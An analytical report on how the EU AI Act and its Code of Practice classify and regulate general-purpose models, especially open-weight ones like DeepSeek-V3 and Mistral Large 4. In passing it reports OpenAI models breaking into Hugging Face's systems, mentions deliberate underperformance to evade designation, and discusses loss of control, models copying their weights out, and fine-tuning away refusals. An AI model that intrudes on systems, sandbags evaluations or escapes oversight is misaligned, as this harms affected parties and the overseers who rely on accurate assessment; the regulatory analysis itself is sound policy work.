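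The system also relies on developers to report themselves. Outsiders can count the weights of a published model, but they usually have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens, and they have little chance of estimating the private synthetic data. If a provider does not report a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The provider's duties would still run from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

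### Models that a company trains but does not release

It is disputed whether a developer has any obligations under the Act for a model it does not release. The duty to notify falls on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary updated in May 2026, Pistillo (2025) calls it "an open question" whether the Act covers internal use.

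Several provisions favor developers. Besides the exclusions for scientific research and for prototypes, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On a plain reading, a company that trains a very large model and uses it only for experiments does not have to notify the Commission.

However, the Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly. Its *General FAQ* includes purely internal use if the company could not supply its customers without the model, or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, lists such uses alongside downloads and paid interfaces. A bank that trained its own model to decide on loans would be a fairly clear case. The case of a developer that uses one model to write code for the next would be less clear, because the developer could call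 the work research and the Commission could call it essential to the product the developer will eventually sell.

The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act does not cover models they keep in-house. The incident is good evidence that an unreleased model can cause harm outside the company, which is a reason to want the Act to cover such models, but it does not show whether the current text covers them.

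For open-weight models, the difficulty is mostly timing. Before training, no company has placed the model on the market, so under a very strict reading of "provider", no one would owe early notice. The Commission therefore expects notice from companies that train a model intending to release it. But companies often decide late whether to release a model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A developer undecided about publishing its weights could claim that it owed no notice yet, and the AI Office might then learn of the model only shortly before release.

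Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth shows how much training compute can go unreported. Epoch AI estimated that Behemoth, still in training in 2025, had used 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used it as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models and published their weights, but did not release Behemoth itself. On the narrow reading, Meta did not have to notify the Commission about Behemoth unless it planned to release it, and the counting rules do not add Behemoth's training compute to the smaller models' totals. The Commission's broad reading is better suited to early warning, but no one can rely on it for purely internal research until a court upholds it or legislators amend the Act.

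### How many open-weight models are above the threshold

At least four models with downloadable weights appear to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list, last updated in mid-2025, contains 33 models from all developers and does not separate open ones from closed ones. These four have public weights:

| Model | Developer | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 |
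| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 |

All four date from 2024, although xAI did not publish Grok-2's weights until August 2025. The total could be higher, because Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold.

The leading open-weight models since then seem to have used less compute. A later table by Epoch AI, with models released up to May 2026, includes these estimates:

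- Moonshot's Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10^24
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: 4.9 × 10^24
- Z.ai's GLM-4.7: 4.4 × 10^24
- DeepSeek-V3.2: 4.2 × 10^24

All four are mixtures of experts, which helps explain how such capable models stay below a threshold that Meta's older dense model easily passed. DeepSeek's models are the best test of a separate question, whether compute is still a good measure of capability.

Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its "likely" estimates accurate to within a factor of ten. The gpt-oss-120b estimate is rated "confident", so the true value could be as high as 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek estimates are rated "likely". The table has no estimates for newer open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5. Some of these, or of the models released since, may have crossed the threshold.

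The number of open and closed models above the threshold will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI points out that a regulator using a compute threshold must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. The Commission can raise it by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without amending the Act itself. A higher threshold would keep the AI Office's workload manageable, but it would also remove the safety duties for older open-weight models that people were still downloading.

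### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. Outsiders should therefore not have to depend on a research institute for this information, but the article sets no deadline for publishing the list.

The Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its AI Act Service Desk includes the duty to publish it in the current text of Article 52, but the page links to the guidelines and not to any list. Some websites describe a list from May 2026 without tracing it to a Commission document, so they are not good evidence that it exists.

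A list would be especially useful for open-weight models. A company that downloads one has no contract with the developer and may have no other way to learn whether the safety duties apply to it. The public also cannot tell whether a developer has notified the Commission, or whether the Commission has accepted its arguments. Llama 3.1 405B could arguably go on the list now, because the transition rule postpones Meta's duties but does not change how the Act classifies the model.

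## DeepSeek-V3: designating a capable model below the threshold

In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a language model that roughly matched the best-known American models of that year. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is about a third of the threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

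A model this far below the threshold normally enters the stricter tier only if the Commission designates it. The Commission could not have designated V3 on release, because Chapter V did not apply until August 2025. But DeepSeek published enough about the model to show how a designation would work and where a provider could challenge it.

### How V3 and R1 compared with other models

DeepSeek's technical report compares V3 with several rivals, including the three below. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software bugs. The figures are percentages.

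| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

V3 beat Llama and GPT-4o on all four tests, while Claude beat V3 on three of them. DeepSeek reported these results itself, but anyone could download the weights and repeat the tests.

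OpenAI's o1, which came out in full the same month, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and was well ahead of V3 in mathematics. It scored 79 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard contest for school students, against 39 for V3. DeepSeek closed that gap within weeks with R1, published on 20 January 2025. It made R1 by training V3's base model further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. R1 scored 80 per cent on the AIME and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where o1 scored 76.

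DeepSeek later reported that R1's extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly a twentieth of the 2.8 million used to train V3. The Commission would add the two together, but the total would still be well under half the threshold.

### What training compute leaves out

A month after R1 appeared, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds. DeepSeek's models are good examples of all three.

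V3 gets much of its efficiency from its design. Most of its layers contain 256 specialist blocks, called experts, but each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that every token uses. The model can therefore store a great deal while doing little arithmetic per token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at low precision, which cut time and cost but not the FLOP count.

Training a model with more compute does not always make it more capable than another. Apertus's developers used about twice as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, but they do not claim to compete with frontier models. A regulator that ranked the two models by training compute would have examined Apertus first, even though V3 is more capable.

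Distillation widens the gap further. DeepSeek used some 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train several smaller models. One of these has about 7 billion weights, and its own training took less than 10^24 FLOP, yet it scored 55 per cent on the AIME, a mathematics contest, against 9 per cent for GPT-4o. The contest is a narrow test, and the small model is much weaker at most other things. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on OpenAI models' outputs. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its web data contained such text but says it did not include it deliberately.

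Reasoning models also shift some computing from training to use. R1 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to generate each token, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes twenty times the compute of a 500-token answer. The extra compute can let the model solve problems it would otherwise fail, but none of it counts towards the 10^25 threshold, because it happens after training. A user with the weights can also decide how much of it to use.

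### Why lawmakers chose it anyway

The case for using training compute as a threshold is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with capability and risk, is easy to quantify, can be known early, and can be verified by outsiders. Benchmarks require a finished model and user counts require one already in use, so both come too late to prevent the release of open weights.

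DeepSeek-V3's training compute can be checked by comparing an estimate based on its weights and training tokens with one based on hardware use. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. If the chips ran at about 35 per cent of the peak speed used in the Commission's example, which is a plausible rate, they would have performed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. This agrees with the estimate from the weights and tokens. Both estimates still rely on DeepSeek's disclosures, and a developer that wanted to hide a training run would disclose less.

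CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" depart from the technologically neutral approach with which the Act began. V3 supports that objection. A recital in the Act calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk, and training compute is not a very strong one if it ranks Apertus above V3. But Heim and Koessler defend compute only as an initial filter, which should lead to closer scrutiny by other means. On that view, a crude filter that is easy to apply is acceptable as long as another mechanism catches the models it misses, which in the Act is designation.

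### Who can start a designation

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model that has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. National authorities, competitors and members of the public cannot start the procedure, though they can send the AI Office evidence. The Commission has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models.

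The AI Office has an advantage with a model like V3 because it can download the weights and run its own tests, but it lacks advance warning. Arguably, DeepSeek would have had to notify the Commission even below the threshold, because Article 52 ties notification to high-impact capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. But a provider would then have to decide for itself that its model matched the best in the world. The Commission's guidance on notices is mostly about estimating FLOP, and few companies are likely to volunteer for the stricter tier.

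### The qualified alert

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The alert must give reasons, the relevant facts and a point of contact for the provider.

An alert needs a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Before voting, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. One third of the members (20 of the current 60) must authorise that request, and the AI Office can refuse it. For V3, the panel might not need the documents, since its members could study the weights and DeepSeek's papers.

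After an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board, in which the member states sit. It may then use its investigative powers, but it is not obliged to investigate or designate. Article 52(4), as the Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, names only alerts about a concrete risk as a trigger for designation. It leaves out alerts that a model meets the conditions for the tier, even though these most resemble a request to designate. The omission probably has little effect, because the Commission can still act on such an alert on its own initiative.

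### Applying the criteria to V3

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria that the Commission must take into account. There are seven, and V3 gives a mixed result.

| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3 | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active per token | Yes, on the total |
| Quality or size of the training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | Yes, close to Llama 3.1 405B |
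| Training compute, or cost, time and energy | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP; about $5.6 million by DeepSeek's estimate | No |
| Types of input and output | Text only | No |
| Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Ahead of GPT-4o on many tests, behind o1 in mathematics | Yes |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | No reliable public figure | Unclear |
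| Number of registered end users | Large worldwide after R1; no reliable EU figure | Probably, after R1 |

The cost figure covers only V3's own training, not earlier research and experiments. Even so, it is low compared with the tens of millions of euros that the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated for training a model at the threshold.

The annex contains no formula and no minimum number of criteria. Recital 111, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission would therefore have to explain why the benchmarks outweigh the low compute. That would not be hard, because compute is a proxy for capability and the benchmarks measure it more directly.

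The two criteria about users fit open weights badly, because a company has to register to use DeepSeek's paid interface but not to download V3 and run it on its own servers. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one download might serve a whole bank and another only an automated test. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure reach. The harms it considers include bias, which becomes systemic because very many people use a model. The 10,000-user presumption is also low for a business product and could apply to a popular but mediocre model, although reach is only one consideration.

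### The hearing, the decision and reassessment

General EU law entitles the provider to a hearing before designation, although Article 52 does not describe one. Article 94 also gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. The Commission must state its reasons and give the provider time to respond, normally at least ten working days. DeepSeek could have argued then that o1 had already surpassed V3. If the Commission had designated V3 anyway, DeepSeek could have asked the EU courts to annul the decision.

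Once the Commission informed DeepSeek of a designation, the four safety duties would have applied and any open-source exemption would have ended. The designation would presumably have covered R1 too, since DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model. A separately trained successor would need a new decision, which is a weakness when a company releases models quickly. DeepSeek published R1 less than four weeks after V3, which is hardly enough time to draft a decision and hear the company's reply.

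After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation, and the Commission can decline to reopen the case. If the Commission reassesses the model but keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The most obvious new reason a provider can give is that other models have improved and its own no longer matches the leaders. This is often reasonable for a closed model, because customers move to newer versions and the company can retire the old one. But people can keep running an open-weight model for years, and a competitor's better release does not reduce its abilities.

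### No designations so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a designation, and the panel had not announced a qualified alert. Article 90 does not require the panel to publish its alerts, so it could have issued one without announcing it.

The Commission appointed the members of the AI Act scientific panel on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, model monitoring, and self-improving AI systems. Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. At their first in-person meeting, on 23 November, members discussed the scope of their work on evaluations and on cyber, biological and other risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific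 panel holds second regular meeting*.

It is too early to call the lack of alerts a failure, and the incidents with closed models were a sensible place to start. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models probably fall in the upper tier because of their compute, so this work does not test whether the panel will find a strong model below the threshold.

The Commission has also put off refining the designation criteria. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported for the news service MLex that an internal document had "de-prioritized" secondary legislation on them for the year. The Commission can still designate models, since Annex XIII is already law, but the first provider to face a designation will have little idea how the Commission weighs compute against benchmarks or users.

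### Dangerous but no longer advanced

The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, and open-weight models lag behind those. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

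Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. It is in the upper tier, and its provider tests it and blocks such requests. In April somebody publishes an open-weight model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that can do the same thing. The danger is at least as great, because users can remove the model's refusals. But closed models have become more capable by then, so on a strict reading the open model does not have high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities, so the model arguably presents no systemic risk either.

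The strict reading has decent counterarguments. The Act refers to the most advanced *models*, in the plural, and a model three months behind the leader may well belong to that group. V3 was in roughly this position, ahead of GPT-4o and behind o1. This argument is weaker for a model six or seven months behind. Article 51(1)(b) also covers a model with an equivalent *impact*, whatever its capabilities. The Commission has said in its published answers that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is the software and tools that people build around a model). The panel can also send an alert about a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, however old.

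The Commission could therefore probably designate the April model, but its decision would rest on the word "impact" and its own reading of the definition. A provider could argue that the definition limits what counts as systemic risk, and no court has ruled on this.

A relative standard can be reasonable. The Commission notes that society may adapt to more advanced models, and in cybersecurity this can happen fairly quickly. Defenders with early access to a strong model can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good one, so a six-month lag is useful if they use it to patch. The lag is much less useful against a pathogen, because nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine in three months based on a benchmark result. For biological risks, an absolute test of what the model enables people to do would make more sense.

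The compute threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it, so Llama 3.1 405B is still classed by default as a model with systemic risk, while newer and better open models trained with less compute are not. The Commission can correct this by designating those models. But it has no reliable early notice of them, so the designation will usually come after people have downloaded the weights.

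### Measuring capability directly

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, asked outside experts how else to classify models. It published six studies in October 2025, and the European Commission (2025) said the work had informed its guidelines for providers.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the study closest to the problem of V3. Because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, the proposal can combine many scores into a simple measure of general capability. It uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighting of benchmarks that best captures the differences between models. The enforcement authority would then pick a reference model, and any model that scored high enough against it would be classed as having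 high-impact capabilities.

The outcome depends mostly on which model the authority chooses as the reference. V3 scored higher than GPT-4o on all four tests in the table above, so it would pass with GPT-4o as the reference, whatever positive weights the authority gave the tests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference, the result would depend on how heavily the authority weighted mathematics. The authority may consider risk as well as law and policy when it chooses, so it could pick a model somewhat behind the frontier and keep it there. That would partly solve the problem of the April model, if the courts accepted that it was consistent with the Act's definition.

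Developers might make a model underperform on purpose to stay out of the tier, so the study discusses countermeasures. It also recommends updating the method every six months and having an expert group oversee the choice of benchmarks. But models can improve a lot in six months, and the tests it suggests, such as HumanEval for programming, no longer separate the leading models well. The method also measures general capability rather than danger, so a model that was average overall but unusually good at virology could score below the reference.

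*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the same collection, examines the existing measure. It covers the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures, the need for standard methods, and the difficulty of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones. Better accounting would make the 10^25 threshold more reliable but would not bring V3 closer to it.

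### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the Annex XIII criteria and the threshold by delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can reach a given capability with less compute, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing lets more developers pass 10^25 FLOP without reaching the frontier.

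Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now sits on the Scientific Panel, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, and a review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission does not appear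 to have adopted a delegated act on either the threshold or the annex since then.

Neither raising nor lowering the threshold works well for open-weight models. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, all four open-weight models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 would leave the systemic-risk tier unless the Commission designated them. If the Commission lowered it to 3 × 10^24, the tier would include V3 and, on Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It would also include Apertus, whose university developers would have the same safety duties as OpenAI.

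A better option is to keep a compute threshold for early warning and add a capability test for models below it. Article 51 already allows the Commission to supplement the threshold with benchmarks and indicators. If the Commission published the qualifying score, a developer like DeepSeek could check its model against it before releasing the weights. However, the Commission would have to keep the test up to date, which would take more work than revising the compute threshold, and it has not yet revised that.

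## Mistral and Meta: what the Code of Practice asks before weights are released

In 2024 Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2, and Meta released those of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI places both models above the compute threshold. A year later the Commission invited both companies to sign the Code of Practice, which Mistral did and Meta declined to do. Both companies have the same duties under Article 55, but signatories have agreed to a detailed procedure for meeting them and must finish most of it before releasing a model's weights.

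### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that Meta would not sign it. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He complained that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). According to TipRanks, he also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Siemens and Airbus, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act.

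Kaplan did not name the measures, but the complaint about scope has some merit. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators. A recital treats independent testing as one option, while the Code normally requires it. The Act also does not mention board committees or a "healthy risk culture", both of which appear in the Code.

The usual reply is that the Code is voluntary, so a company that finds a measure excessive can meet the duty in another way. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that companies that do not sign "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*.

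The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker. A company that refuses the Code is left with Article 55, which covers in a few lines what the Code's safety chapter covers in 40 pages. Meta could also have signed only part of the Code, because the Commission had already said that signatories could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, 2025).

Mistral and several other European companies had just asked for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Google signed the Code of Practice but warned about steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns*.

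### Who has signed and what they gain

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act's transparency and copyright obligations. The list was longer in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories.

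Only some open-weight developers have signed the Code of Practice. Of the four companies behind the open-weight models that Epoch AI placed above the threshold, Mistral signed the full Code, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta and Nvidia are not listed as signatories. The leading Chinese developers are not listed either.

Signing does not prove that a company complies. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the Code's drafters, reproduces the opening clause, under which adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. But a signatory that follows the Code has a known standard to meet, because the AI Office checks it against the Code instead of asking it to justify its whole approach from scratch.

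The Commission also promises signatories more trust. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to give fuller answers (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Signatories were also expected to face smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and the promise of closer scrutiny if they refuse does put some pressure on them.

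Meta must therefore make its own case that its tests, safeguards and incident procedures satisfy Article 55. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those the Code requires and explains the differences. A non-signer that does this still has to work through the Code, but it can skip a measure if it has a good substitute.

### Mistral Large 4

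Mistral's latest large release illustrates how the procedure would work. On 6 October 2026, the company released Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", through its public API. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026), but published them on 29 October. The model is a mixture of experts with a trillion weights, about 50 billion of them active at a time.

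Mistral does not appear to have published a figure for training compute. However, Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained it from scratch on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months. Nvidia rates these chips at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 35 per cent of peak speed, the rate that fitted DeepSeek-V3, this gives:

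4,000 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The total passes the threshold at any utilisation above about 19 per cent. A check based on the model's size is less clear. Franzen gives a figure of 49 billion active weights. A model of that size would need about 34 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and more than 60 trillion, which is a great deal of text, to reach 1.8 × 10^25. Large 4 is probably in the upper tier, but the estimate is rough.

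Mistral could also argue that Large 4 does not match the most advanced models. Mistral published blind comparisons of coding answers in which graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 per cent of prompts. If Large 4 is in the tier and the Commission has accepted no such argument, the Code's deadlines imply the following dates.

| Step | Deadline in the Code | Latest date for Large 4 |
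|---|---|---|
| Approve a safety framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and two weeks before the model goes on the market | 22 September |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval | 29 September |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | When the model goes on the market | 6 October |
| Give it the full report, if an interim one came first | 15 business days later | 27 October |
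| Reassess the retrained model | Before the new version is available | 29 October |
| Give the AI Office the updated report | Five business days after approval | 5 November |

The first four rows count from 6 October because the preview already placed the model on the market. The Code treats the publication of the weights three weeks later as a change to an existing model, which affects what the AI Office can know when the weights come out.

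### The framework and the risks it covers

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. The first is to adopt a framework, a standing document on how the company assesses and limits systemic risk. The framework must define levels of dangerous capability, describe the safeguards for each level, and estimate when the company's models will reach the next one. The company must review it at least once a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), drawn mainly from the Code, which companies can use as a starting point for their first framework.

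For each model, the company must then identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or democratic processes, and write scenarios describing how each one could come about.

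The plan to publish weights matters even at this early stage because the Code's list of risk sources includes the model's "release and distribution strategies" and its "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". A scenario for a hosted model might involve an attacker who tries to trick it into writing malicious code and loses their account after a few attempts. In the scenario for Large 4, the attacker has a private copy and can make unlimited attempts without the risk of losing an account.

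Cyber offence is the obvious risk to study, because Mistral sells Large 4 for cyber defence. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model scored 79 per cent on CyberGym-E2E, a test of finding, reproducing and patching real memory-safety bugs. Attackers also need to find and reproduce bugs. Some of Mistral's customers already run the model as a team of agents that look for ways into the customers' own applications, and nothing in the weights prevents users from running such agents against applications they don't own.

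### Testing a model that users can retrain

Signatories must evaluate a model with methods that are at least state of the art. Their efforts to draw out its capabilities must at least match the "model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario. If those actors could fine-tune the model or connect it to hacking tools, the evaluators must do the same.

Refusal rates matter less for an open-weight release because users can retrain the model. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests across three public sets of test prompts, the highest rate it measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51 per cent. The 96.6 per cent figure applies to the model as Mistral published it, so it helps predict how Large 4 will respond to an ordinary user who downloads it and changes nothing, but is of very little use for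 predicting what a criminal group could do after spending a few days training the refusals out.

The Code requires companies to test the safeguards they rely on against "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking". The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability. A company that hosts its model can rely mostly on the first estimate, but one that publishes the weights should assume that determined attackers will have access to the model's full capability.

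The Code describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for model evaluations, for most risks and methods. It also recommends giving evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that the developer never trained to refuse requests. Mistral published Large 4's weights only 17 business days after the preview, and was still training the model for most of that time. Testing could have begun before the preview, and signatories do not have to repeat work that remains valid, but a full evaluation of the final version would be hard to fit into that schedule.

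Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. A signatory can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when assessing the risk.

Mistral planned the preview as a period of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, and it quotes the consultancy Booz Allen on how well Large 4 finds vulnerabilities in source code. This is good evidence that the model is useful, but the Code requires evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the company to measure how dangerous the model is. A satisfied business partner may not be independent and has no particular reason to measure danger.

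### Safeguards after publication

The Code requires a signatory's safeguards to be robust enough for the risk, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". It lists examples of safeguards, and publishing the weights affects them in very different ways.

Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing requests. The provider can offer downstream developers safety tools, but those who want to misuse the model will not install them.

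Filtering the training data is harder to undo. If a developer removes detailed material on pathogens before training, a user who wants the model to have that knowledge must find the material and train the model on it. Filtering works less well for cyber risks, because a model that knows nothing about software flaws would be a poor programmer and useless for defence. It is also difficult for outsiders to check what a developer has filtered. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company no marks for disclosing how it acquires data, and quoted Mistral's statement that it does not communicate about its training datasets.

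Staged access is the safeguard best suited to an open release. The Code's examples include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Mistral did this with its preview of Large 4, and for three weeks it could watch how people used the model, block accounts or cancel the release. How much this achieves depends on what the company looks for. Mistral says it used the period to collect feedback and improve the model's coding and cyber skills, so the published version was more capable than the one people had been testing.

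Openness provides some safety, which is Mistral's main argument for releasing the model. The company argues that security teams cannot depend entirely on closed models, whose safety systems may block legitimate defensive work. A hospital that runs Large 4 on its own servers can scan its code for flaws without sending that code to anyone or worrying that the provider will change its rules. This is a real benefit, but attackers get the same freedom from the provider's rules, and the Code requires Mistral to weigh the risks whatever the benefits are.

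### Protecting weights that will soon be public

Signatories must keep a model's security measures in place "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The threats they must guard against include criminal groups comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The measures include a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encryption, background checks on staff, and isolation to stop the model from copying itself to outside systems.

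Protecting weights from theft before release matters even for a company that intends to give them away, because a theft would take away its chance to find a danger and decide against release. For Mistral's Large 4, the duty would have run through training and the preview and ended on 29 October. Any version that Mistral did not publish, such as one that does not refuse requests, would presumably still need protection.

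A second clause exempts a model from the security duty if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can already download. This makes sense because nobody needs to steal a weaker model when they can download a better one. Every strong open-weight release therefore relaxes the security duties of other companies, including those with closed models. For example, if somebody publishes a model better than a signatory's second-best product, the Code no longer requires the signatory to secure that product.

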